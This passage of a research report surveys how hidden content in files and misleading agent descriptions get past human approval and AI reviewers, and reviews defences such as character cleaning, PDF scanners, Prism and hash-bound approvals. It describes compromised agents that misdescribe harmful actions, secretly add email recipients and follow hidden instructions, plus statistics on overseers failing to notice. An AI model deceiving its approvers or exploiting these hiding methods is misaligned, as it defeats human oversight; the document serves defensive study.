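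MCP also lets a server send the user a question, which the server itself writes. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical questions, and both payments went through once the user's side accepted. The standard already tells developers to handle sensitive requests another way.

European payment law goes further than any of these recommendations. When a customer approves an online payment with a code, the code must be linked to the amount and the payee, and the customer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

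### "What you see is what you sign"

The European rule applies an older principle from digital signatures. A digital signature is a value that a device calculates from a piece of data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that data. A successful check proves that somebody used the secret key to sign the data, but not that the key's owner saw the data.

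The principle of "what you see is what you sign" addresses this problem by requiring the signer's screen to show exactly what the signature covers. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, it fails when the party that controls the display benefits from a mismatch. With an AI agent, that party is often the agent, because the approval request appears in a chat or terminal that the agent writes to. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the attacker also writes the question that the overseer answers. Moving the approval to the user's phone does not help if the phone displays the agent's description.

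The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows what happens when only the display is wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion, the largest in any cryptocurrency theft up to that time. No language model was involved. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction. The approvers used a website run by another company, Safe.

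*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers altered the website through a Safe developer's computer. The altered site behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's staff opened what looked like a routine internal transfer, the site sent their signing devices a different request, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive said all the signers saw the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

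The signatures were genuine, so the wallet accepted them. Requiring three signers added little protection, because all three relied on the same website, which showed them a false screen.

The signing devices could have given staff a separate view of the request, but they probably showed data that people cannot read. Rivas and colleagues displayed both requests in a common wallet program and found that they differed slightly, mainly in long strings of code. One field showed a different type of operation, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type in January, so even a signer who noticed the field might have accepted it. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the staff trusted the website and signed without carefully checking the contents.

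### What an audit log has to keep

Suppose an auditor asks a month later why the company paid account 81, then opens the invoice and sees account 18. If the log contains only a picture of the page, text copied from the screen, or the agent's summary, it lacks the characters that would explain the payment. With the picture or copied text, the agent seems to have made an inexplicable mistake, while the summary gives the auditor only the agent's own description of what it did.

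Cleaning a log can also destroy evidence. If a logging program deletes invisible characters or replaces look-alike letters, it records a text that the model never received. Model Context Protocol's one-line recommendation that applications log tool use for audits does not specify what an entry should contain. The standard's page on log messages also calls for servers to remove sensitive information. This makes sense for passwords, but the deletion may also remove the passage that changed the agent's behavior. A company can keep an unaltered copy that only a few people may open, and mark every deletion in the version that everyone else uses.

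The log has to preserve all three objects as they were at the time, because running the file through the system again may not reproduce them. The vendor may have changed its extractor, as OpenAI apparently did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a website can send the auditor a different page from the one it sent the agent.

| What the auditor has to establish | What the log should keep |
|---|---|
| What the screen showed | An image of the confirmation window and the displayed document, with the name and version of the viewing software |
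| What the model read | The original file, the exact text or images sent to the model, and the instruction files and tool descriptions it loaded |
| What the system carried out | The full tool call and its result, recorded by software that the agent cannot change |

To save space, a company might store only a hash of a file, a short value calculated from its bytes. If one byte changes, the hash almost certainly changes too, so an auditor can test whether a surviving copy is the original. But nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so if the original is gone, the hash shows only that it once existed.

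Actions need an independent record because an agent may describe its own behavior wrongly. Hossain and colleagues built a recorder that captures the calls an agent actually makes and never uses the agent's account of them. It also tracks which files were used to make other files, so it can trace the attachment for the auditor back to the raw invoice rows. When part of that history is missing, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

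The frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited store an approval as a flag that someone with database access could change. By their reading, none produces a record that an outsider could verify. The flag also doesn't show what the person approved, which an auditor needs to know. The researchers' system has the user's phone sign the details of the action, and it links each log entry to the previous one so that later changes are detectable.

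Signatures can preserve evidence of tampering, as they did at Bybit. According to Rivas and colleagues, the altered website restored the original transaction details after each signature, so Safe's system stored a normal transfer with a signature that did not match it. Checking the signature against the transfer would have exposed the fraud before the money moved, and Safe has since added that check.

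Complete logs take up storage and collect private documents that a company would like to keep in as few places as possible. But without them, people may be unable to find out what an agent did. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) named being able to find this out as one of the things they care about when they give an agent permissions.

### How often overseers notice

People rarely notice that an agent has been misled. Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering e-mail. Each agent had been compromised, for example by a hidden note in a résumé. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

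Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases when they saw only a general disclaimer at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and a warning that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The comparison between the warnings is rough because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Three-quarters of the participants had said beforehand that they often check AI output. They weren't necessarily careless, though, because the note in the résumé was hidden and detectable only through its effect on the agent's answer.

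Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of whether people refuse a dangerous command when the danger is in plain view. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent in a practice environment, and one approval prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

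More informative approval windows can improve decisions. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval window and asked them to judge 12 actions, half of them harmful.

| The window showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
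| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two windows could be due to chance, but the drop from 55.0% to 32.5% is large. The fuller log also more than doubled the time per decision. In real work, where most requests are harmless and the next one arrives within seconds, people may not spend 30 seconds on each. Half of the actions in the experiment were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more alert than they would be at their jobs.

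### If people don't read closely, does hiding matter?

These results support the objection that an attacker gains little by hiding a dangerous command if about six in seven people approve one they can see. On this view, an organization should worry more about tired reviewers than about invisible characters.

The objection underestimates how much one attentive reader can protect the others. Suppose 20 people each open the same template, and each has a 13.6% chance of noticing a visible false clause. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.864²⁰, or about 95%, and that person can warn the rest. Real readers are not fully independent, so 95% is too optimistic. Still, they have some chance of catching a visible clause, whereas if the clause is absent from the human view, even 200 careful readers won't find it by reading.

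Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The comparison is not exact, because many of the prompts are for harmless commands, but it suggests that people consider some requests more carefully than others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the share of unwanted actions blocked was 25 percentage points higher among participants who decided about actions as they came up than among those who relied mainly on rules they had written beforehand. The figure comes from an early sample of 94 people, with only 16 in the group that wrote rules, but it is still evidence that a decision at the prompt can be useful.

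The objection is right that accurate approval windows won't be enough if there are too many of them. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. An organization therefore needs fewer requests as well as accurate ones. But fewer requests, more training or extra time would not have helped the employee who carefully checked account 18 unless the screen had also shown what the agent was about to do.

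### When a second AI reviewer helps

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual users of Claude Code. It replaces most approval prompts with an AI reviewer that automatically checks each action. In the study with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall during long sessions.

Adding human review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The figures come from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that a person clicking through routine prompts is the safer choice. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

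How well a second model reviews an agent's action depends on the description it receives. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current models to approve or refuse an e-mail. The user had asked an agent to send a report to the boss, and the agent had secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the e-mail when they received the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when they received a description that separate software had generated from the actual e-mail. Across all the attacks in the test, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the accurate one. With the accurate description, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

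A second model has the same blind spot as the first if it reads the same altered text. Li's spreadsheet misled each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which four different companies run, in at least nine of ten trials. The models probably all made the same kind of extraction error, much as Bybit's signers all relied on one website. An overseer who asked all four might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

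The second reviewer has to receive something that the first did not, such as an image of the page or an independent record of the action. A reviewer that receives only the image may miss something in the text, as the tests with faint and shaded text showed. In the invoice example, ten more models given the same extracted text would all confirm account 81, but a model given both the text and an image of the page could report that the page shows 18.

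## Removing or flagging hidden content before the model reads it

Before a model receives a file, software can delete hidden characters, refuse the file, or warn someone. This works well for invisible characters and less reliably for look-alike letters. In PDF and Office files, it catches only some of the differences between what people see and what the model reads.

### Cleaning text in order

Suppose an e-mail contains a supplier's name with a zero-width character in the middle and a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. A thorough cleaning program would go through five steps:

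1. Search the text for invisible characters and direction controls that have no reason to be there.
2. Delete them, or refuse the whole text.
3. Replace look-alikes with the standard letter, here the Latin "a".
4. Normalize the text, so that different ways of storing the same character become one.
5. Record what changed.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the text exactly as it arrived with the cleaned version and raising an alert if invisible characters have disappeared. It also recommends testing that the safety filter and the model handle such characters in the same way. If the filter checks a cleaned copy but the model receives the original, the model reads invisible characters that the filter didn't check.

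Many programs normalize text to a standard form called NFKC, which replaces stylized variants of a character with the plain one. It turns an ornate mathematical "s" into an ordinary "s", but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" alone because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a". NFKC can also erase differences that matter, such as by turning 10² into 102.

The order of these two steps can affect the result. According to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, Unicode's list of look-alikes and NFKC convert 31 characters differently. One is the old-fashioned long s (ſ), which looks like an "f" but stands for an "s".

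Deleting hidden characters once may not be enough. The AWS guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that Java stores each tag character in two halves, so deleting a tag character can bring stray halves together to form a new one. Amazon's sample Java code therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, while its Python code needs only one pass.

Programs also differ in whether they mark what they remove. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defense for AI résumé screening, leaves a marker wherever it removes a suspected instruction, so an auditor can see that something was removed. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, replaces certain control characters with a visible symbol but deletes zero-width characters and direction controls without leaving a mark in the text. Its last step also inserts a zero-width character to keep outside text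 from escaping a quoted block. An auditor who finds an invisible character in a model's input therefore can't assume it came from the document.

### Text that needs its invisible characters

Deleting every zero-width character can change what a text says. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it. The two words look different because the character keeps two letters from connecting. If a program deletes it before the model reads the file, the person still sees "a letter" but the model reads "names". In Sinhala, deleting a zero-width joiner misspells "Sri Lanka". The deletion list in *enclawed* includes both characters.

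The Unicode Consortium suggests a more careful rule for names such as user names and web addresses, which allows a joiner only next to letters whose shape it can change. Joiners are rare enough that checking their neighbors takes little time. The rule is imperfect, since most of the sequences it allows in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner. But it avoids most of the damage, and a program that cleans ordinary text could use the same idea.

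Deleting tag characters does much less harm. The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags, which AWS considers unimportant for most business uses. A program can avoid this by exempting those three flags, as Microsoft did in its e-mail rule.

### What Unicode's look-alike list is for

The Unicode Consortium designed its list of look-alikes for comparing two texts, not for rewriting them. A program puts the characters of each text in display order, drops the invisible ones, and replaces each remaining character with the standard character for its shape. If the results match, the two texts look alike. The word "paypal" gives the same result with a Cyrillic "а" as it does in all Latin letters, so a website that already has a user named "paypal" could refuse to register the Cyrillic version.

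The Unicode Consortium warns that these results are not meant for display. The digit 1 becomes a lowercase "l" in them, because the two can look the same. If a cleaning program passed the results to a payment agent, account 18 would arrive as "l8".

Even when the list is used only for detection, it has to be combined with context. Ordinary words in Latin letters often have Cyrillic look-alikes, and vice versa, so a simple check flags many harmless words. For example, the Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is normal in a web address with a Russian ending but suspicious in one ending in ".com".

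### Guidance for source code

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) advises against banning direction controls in programs, because comments in Arabic or Hebrew may need them. It recommends that editors display code according to its logical structure and offer an option to show invisible characters without switching off their effect. It also recommends that tools remove unnecessary direction controls and insert those needed to display a line correctly.

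For look-alikes, it recommends a warning when two different names in a program look the same. In one of its examples, a program uses a Latin "i" for one counter and a Cyrillic "і" for another. The program appears to set every number in a table to zero but changes only those on the diagonal. This mix-up can happen by accident if a programmer forgets to switch keyboards.

The Unicode Consortium considers it a mistake to highlight every letter that resembles a Latin one, as some editors do. People who write in Cyrillic would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off, even though they are most likely to mix up the letters by accident. The Consortium also says that programming languages should not silently normalize the text inside strings.

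Amazon's advice to delete is simpler because it covers only tag characters in text meant for a model, where they have almost no legitimate use. Amazon still tells developers to keep other defenses against prompt injection in place. Graves considers a filter in the tokenizer the most robust option, since the model would then never receive the hidden text, and also suggests flagging any attempt by an agent to use a program to decode invisible characters.

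### What cleaning restored

Some of the clearest measurements of cleaning come from tests of AI-text detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors, setting each to flag 1% of unaltered human writing and then inserting zero-width characters into both human and AI-written texts.

One detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, wrongly flagged 98.5% of the altered human texts as AI-generated. Cleaning the texts reduced this to 1.0%. Binoculars, a newer detector, wrongly flagged 62% of the altered human texts, and its error rate also returned to normal after cleaning. Using a stronger language model made a third detector, Fast-DetectGPT, more accurate on unaltered text but increased the share of altered human texts it wrongly flagged from 2% to 99.9%.

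Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The rest differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original text. The test was severe because the insertions broke up nearly every sequence of three characters. A few stray characters copied from a website would probably do much less harm. But a teacher who relied on a detector that doesn't clean its input could accuse an honest student because of invisible characters.

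Look-alike letters were harder to reverse. Only 31% of the documents containing them were restored byte for byte, mainly because the researchers' table lacked one look-alike of the capital "I". Detection still recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

A longer table reversed more substitutions but was not better overall. Shill and Nandi compared their 47 replacements with the 1,861 replacements in Unicode's list that produce a basic Latin letter, digit or symbol. On a second collection of texts, the full list reversed 98.0% of the substitutions and the short list reversed 61.8%. But on the first collection, the full list also rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short list. The full list increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors, while the short list increased them for none.

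These results make the short table look somewhat better than it is. It covers the characters used for substitutions in the first collection, but real attackers can choose others. All the texts were also in English, where replacing a Cyrillic letter with a Latin one rarely does harm. In a Russian document, the same table would damage ordinary words.

Cleaning restored none of the documents in which the researchers had replaced words with synonyms, because every character in them was already normal.

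### Clean the text in use, not the training data

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that cleaning text helps when a detector is in use but can hurt when developers apply it to the training data. Their training collection included altered copies of the same articles, some with look-alike characters and some with zero-width ones. Cleaning turned many of these copies back into the original, and the deduplication program then removed them. One source collection lost 35.4% of its texts, and the detector never learned what altered text looks like.

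The table shows the share of AI-written texts that four versions of the detector caught when set to flag 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Text in use | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5% |

The differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, since training one version several times with different random starting points gave results up to 10.7 points apart. The drop in the last row is more convincing because it comes almost entirely from the two kinds of alteration that cleaning removes. The detector in that row caught 11.1% of the texts with look-alikes and 1.1% of those with zero-width characters, while the version in the first row caught 97.0% of both.

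A developer who cleans the training data therefore relies on every later user to clean the input too. Training on raw text gives some protection if a user forgets. Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether the method works in other scripts.

### Remove, reject or warn

After finding a suspicious character, software can remove it, reject the text or warn someone.

| Response | Main advantage | Main cost | Good use |
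|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Work continues without interruption | May change the meaning or hide an attempted attack | Tag characters in ordinary prose |
| Reject | No altered text reaches the model | Blocks some honest files | Account numbers, file names |
| Warn | Leaves the text intact | Depends on someone noticing and understanding the warning | Source code, text in several scripts |

The best response also depends on who can fix the problem. The Unicode Consortium suggests refusing a suspicious e-mail address at registration, possibly with a right of appeal, but marking it with a wavy underline when it appears in an incoming message. The person registering can choose another address, but the recipient can't change the sender's.

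Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filter for AI applications, can detect or block text with tag characters but can't remove the characters and pass on the rest. AWS therefore advises companies to test it on their normal traffic first and count the false alarms. Warnings are the least disruptive option but also the least effective. In the study of compromised agents, only a quarter of participants noticed anything even when a warning interrupted the work.

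Removing hidden content works best when the program records what it removed. If a program silently deletes invisible instructions from a Skill, the model doesn't read them, but nobody learns that someone tampered with the file. *Unvalidated Trust* suggests logging every deleted or replaced character and requiring approval when a risky one appears near program code or a database query.

### Filters for web pages and documents

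Cleaning characters does not help when the hidden text is in ordinary letters, such as white print on a white page. In that case, the software must work out what a reader would see. *ResumeShield* first keeps only what a browser would display, dropping comments, metadata and hidden elements. It then removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike characters and searches for typical instructions. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports that such cleaning makes models follow hidden instructions less often, but warns that a search system may also find less of the relevant material. For example, cleaning can remove image descriptions and collapsed menus that contain the answer to a question.

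Current PDF filters catch only some hidden content. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, the only extractor in their comparison advertised as protecting against hidden prompts. It stopped three of the 11 kinds of hidden text: near-zero type, text squashed to zero height, and layers that are switched off. It let through the other eight, as well as some replaced text and changed reading orders. The scanner in an open-source toolkit detected six of the 11.

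The AI service Kimi seems to filter hidden text by paragraph. It mostly ignored whole hidden paragraphs but still read a few hidden characters attached to the end of a visible code. Such a filter could block a long hidden passage but miss a hidden digit added to an account number.

A filter that checks for known hiding tricks can miss new ones. *PhantomLint* (2025) therefore aims to detect hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages regardless of how the author hid them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a collection of test files with hidden prompts, calls *PhantomLint* the closest earlier work and says it looks for differences between what the model receives and what a person sees.

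### A fast scanner for PDFs

Liu and Ming's own scanner looks for PDF structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text or incomplete font information, rather than particular words. It took under 0.3 seconds per paper on average, compared with over 20 seconds for converting the pages to images and recognizing the text. At those speeds, checking all 4,722 papers in their test would take less than 24 minutes instead of more than 26 hours.

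The scanner flagged all 25 of the researchers' test files, but they had written its rules for exactly those gaps, so this is little evidence that it would catch new ones. It flagged five of seven samples from the open-source toolkit. The two it missed hid text in metadata and in zero-width characters, so the scanner doesn't replace character cleaning.

The table shows how often it flagged ordinary files.

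| Type of finding | 5,000 web PDFs | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Replaced text and hidden text are rare enough that a person could look at each case. Each appears in about two dozen files in the web collection, and replaced text appears in just one of the academic papers.

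In a manual check of 30 of the scanner's high-confidence font findings, all were harmless, and most came from papers written with LaTeX. Ambiguous reading order is also normal, because any page with columns or a table can have it. A journal that rejected every flagged file would turn away hundreds of honest authors, so Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner only to choose which files need a closer check.

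### What these filters miss

Most of these filters look for text that a reader can't see, text that gives an AI system instructions, or both. They miss the unscaled total in the budget spreadsheet, the changed word order on the contract slide and the misread font that turns "ABC" into "CAB", because none of these involves hidden text or instructions.

Stricter settings would not solve this. A filter triggered by large numbers, columns or unusual fonts would constantly flag ordinary business documents and still could not identify which total the reader saw. The software has to compare the extracted text with the displayed page to identify that total.

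## Giving the person and the model the same view

To catch the differences that filters miss, developers have to bring the person's view and the model's view together. They have tried having the model read the displayed page, rebuilding the page's content from the file, comparing the two views, and showing the person what the model received.

### Reading the page as an image

The most direct design renders each page as a person would see it and gives the model only the image. Text that the page doesn't display can't reach the model. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defense against differences in a PDF's text layer, as long as a service uses it for every document.

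Gemini's web chat apparently doesn't. None of the 25 gaps misled it in one-page documents, so Liu and Ming added harmless filler pages and put the altered page at the end. The table shows how many gaps misled the chat.

| Type of gap | 1, 40 or 80 pages | 120 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden text | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Changed reading order | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Font decoding | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
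| All | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

The chat probably switches from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, and it doesn't notify the user. A company could test it on short invoices, find no problem, and then upload a 200-page contract. At 120 pages, the chat did even worse than Gemini's programming interface, where 12 gaps misled the model in one-page documents.

The likely reason is cost, since drawing and processing an image of each extra page is far more expensive than extracting its text. Liu and Ming also suspect cost, although their test shows only that the behavior changed, not why.

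A service can also send the model page images and still include the extracted text. Anthropic tells developers that Claude receives both the text and an image of each PDF page, and that the text alone typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page. Anthropic's *PDF support* allows up to 600 pages per request, or 100 for models that can take in less text at once. OpenAI's interface also sends both text and page images. Yet most of the 25 gaps misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If both services sent page images during the tests, having them did not stop the models from relying on the text.

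Office files often don't get this protection. Google's *Document understanding* says Gemini uses vision to read PDFs of up to 1,000 pages but receives other document types as plain text, without charts or formatting. Converting a spreadsheet to page images first would help only if the converter displays it correctly. One of the two rendering programs Li used misread the number format of the budget total, so the image could show the wrong amount.

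Browser agents can also work from images. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition for finding information on live websites. Its model receives screenshots instead of the page's code. It can request a short piece of the page's text up to five times per task, but only to verify a value it has already read on the screen. Some sites use a special font that displays unusual characters as digits, and the software replaces those characters with question marks so the model doesn't mistake them for the real value.

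Even then, the model and the surrounding software at first worked with screenshots of different sizes. The model's interface shrank each one to about three-quarters of its width and height, so the agent's clicks landed in the wrong places. Han fixed this by shrinking the screenshots before sending them. Successes on 24 test tasks rose from 8 to 20, although that version also included other changes.

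Page images also leave the perception problems described earlier, such as faint text that a model reads and a person overlooks.

### Rebuilding the human view from the file

Li's defense, Prism, works out what an Office program would display without drawing the page. The format's specification determines most of this, including which rows Excel hides and how it displays a number. Prism goes through five steps:

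1. It collects the text in the file, including cells, footers and text boxes.
2. It keeps what is visible in the default view. This can depend on context. White text disappears only if the page is white too, and a footer counts only if the document uses it.
3. It applies the display rules, so the stored 1,000,000 becomes $1,000.
4. It puts the pieces in the order that the format defines. For floating text boxes in Word, it uses a rule of thumb that treats boxes at nearly the same height as one line.
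5. It joins the pieces into the text that the model receives.

For a file f, Li writes the result as

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

where "atoms" are the collected pieces of text and the innermost step comes first. No language model takes part in these steps, so a sentence in the document can't persuade Prism to do something else.

The specification leaves some cases open. For example, a Word paragraph might read "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box. A person may read "the contract is not valid", depending on where the program places the box. Markitdown leaves out "not", and Docling, another extractor, puts it after the paragraph.

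In such cases, Prism renders the document with two separately developed programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a vision model transcribes both images. Prism uses the transcribed text if the two versions agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ.

Prism recovered what a person sees in all five of Li's original test documents and in 28 further files with different values, wording and hiding places. Three models gave wrong answers all 84 times when they received markitdown's text from the 28 files, and never when they received Prism's. The fallback also found the correct reading order in all 14 slide layouts that had only one sensible order.

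The perfect score on the 28 files is limited evidence because the files used four mechanisms that Prism was designed to handle. The result shows that Prism doesn't depend on particular words or numbers, but not that it would handle a new mechanism.

The five steps take about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown. The fallback takes about 12 seconds, so the overall processing time depends on how often a file needs it. The table applies Li's estimates to 1,000 files of each type, processed one at a time.

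| File type | Share that needs the fallback | Total time for 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 4% | 8 minutes |
| Word | 21% | 42 minutes |
| PowerPoint | 99% | 3.3 hours |

Prism is practical for most spreadsheets and Word documents, but for presentations it saves little or nothing compared with reading every page as an image.

Li acknowledges that the fast steps don't yet handle chart text or printed headers in Excel, or the text of PowerPoint slides. They can also miss text that is too small to read or blends into a background picture, and Li has not tested whether the fallback catches it. Li also notes that the two rendering programs may make the same mistake, and that text on the page might influence the order in which the vision model transcribes it.

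### Comparing the two views

A system can also keep both views and report where they differ. Liu and Ming want AI services to decide which differences are legitimate and block the rest. The views don't have to be identical. For example, an image description for blind readers is a legitimate addition to the extracted text.

*PhantomLint* makes this kind of comparison only for passages in the extracted text that resemble instructions to an AI system. For each passage, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should be, runs text recognition on the image, and reports any suspicious words that are missing. It found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one and did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible.

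In 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, *PhantomLint* raised three alarms, all false. The text-recognition software had misread very small print or letters outside the English alphabet. On a laptop, the check averaged 68 seconds per paper, or about 62 hours in total.

*PhantomLint*'s low number of false alarms depends partly on how little it compares. A false security certification doesn't resemble an instruction, so *PhantomLint* would not check it against the page. It also looks only for words that are in the text but not in the picture, so it can't detect a footer that an extractor has dropped. In Liu and Ming's terms, it partly tests soundness and doesn't test completeness.

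Prism's checking mode compares an extractor's text with the rebuilt human view to find both additions and omissions. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. Some of those flags were for real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide, but Li counted them all as false alarms. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The checking mode also ignores differences in line order, since many ordinary presentations store their text out of order. It would therefore not flag a slide like the one with the reversed contract clause, which Prism handles correctly when it replaces the extractor.

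Comparison software must also account for what people can see. Text-recognition software can read near-white letters on a white page, so *PhantomLint* blurs low-contrast areas before running it. Human judgments can help set the threshold for what counts as readable. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on people's choices between words with look-alike letters. In 86% of cases, the model picked the word that people found more readable. A similar model for faint or tiny print would need its own data.

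### Agents that look for themselves

Some agents compare views without special software. Li's records of the coding agents' actions help explain why they performed so differently. Codex and Copilot CLI, which the test documents usually misled, relied on text from standard extraction tools. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In one answer, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

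The result often depended on whether the agent took one particular step. Antigravity usually applied the number format but never read the footer with the pressure limit, so it gave the wrong answer in all ten of those trials. Claude Code always found the footer but never applied the number format. An agent may also inspect a file in one run and not in the next, so a company can't assume that an agent that passes a test once will pass it again.

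Li's Notion test gives the clearest evidence that checking the rendered page helps. The two models that used only the extracted text were always misled, while Grok 4.6, which also looked at the page, never was.

The fourth model, GLM-5.3, is the most informative case because it looked at the rendered page for only one of the five documents, the manual with the limit in its footer. It answered correctly in all ten trials with that document and incorrectly in all 40 trials with the others. Li did not assign which models would look at the rendered page, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But such a large difference within one model is hard to explain except by whether it looked. A product could require that step instead of leaving it to the model.

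Software can compare a web page's code with its styling. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser tool that checks each piece of text for signs that the browser doesn't display it. The prototype checks only transparency and font size, so it would miss white text on a white page.

Such checks become unreliable when an attacker controls both sides of the comparison. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a second model that compares an agent's planned click with the page's code. This model can detect when a button is part of an advertisement, but an advertiser who can change the advertisement's code can make the code match the picture. Using a second model from another company did not fully solve the problem either.

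### Showing the person what the model received

The person can also view the text the model reads. If an AI service displayed the extracted text next to the page, a manager would see 1,000,000 beside $1,000 and could ask which was right.

Showing the person all the text the model read would help little with a long contract, because few people would read the same document twice. Showing only the details that an action depends on, such as the account number and amount of a payment, is more practical. The display also has to make hidden characters visible, or the person will miss them again. According to Kodathala and colleagues, when the agent program OpenClaw asks for permission to run a command, its approval window already shows invisible characters as visible codes and limits the length of the text.

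### Tying approval to the exact content

To keep an action from changing after approval, a system can use a hash of it as a cryptographic fingerprint. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that works as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed action to a separate computer that it can't control.
2. That computer writes the action in a standard form, stores it and calculates its fingerprint.
3. The user's phone displays the action, using text generated from the stored version instead of the agent's description.
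4. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that includes the fingerprint.
5. The separate computer carries out the stored action once. If the agent has sent different details in the meantime, the fingerprints don't match and nothing happens.

In simulations, attackers who changed an approved action or reused an old approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never when it covered the exact action. Another simulation used 609 cases from a standard collection of agent tests, with an agent that described a harmful action as the one the user wanted. These attacks succeeded in 54% of cases when the approver saw only the agent's description, and in 3% when the approver saw text generated from the actual action and compared it with the task.

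When the simulated approver trusted the agent's explanation, which the phone also showed, the better display made no difference and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%. These approvers were programs with assumed habits, so the figures don't predict how people would behave, but they do give designers a reason to leave out the agent's explanation.

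The researchers also used a program for analyzing security protocols to prove that an action can run only if the user approved it. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted text, that only the owner can register the phone, and that the approval page shows the action accurately. The phone signs the action's fingerprint without displaying the action itself, so the page could still show one action and have the phone sign another, much as happened at Bybit.

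Some software already ties approval to the exact action. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stopped when the details had changed after approval. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit fingerprints the whole action and also rejected altered versions.

Payment standards use the same principle. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for purchases that an AI agent makes for someone. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the merchant sign the cart's contents and price. A "trusted surface", which must not use a language model, then shows the customer the purchase and obtains their signature. The display comes before the signature, as *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) sets out. A fingerprint ties the approval to that cart, and the merchant must check the fingerprint before completing the sale.

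The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, can use AP2 to tie a payment to what UCP calls the "specific state of the cart". According to AP2, further work on its core specification will take place in FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards.

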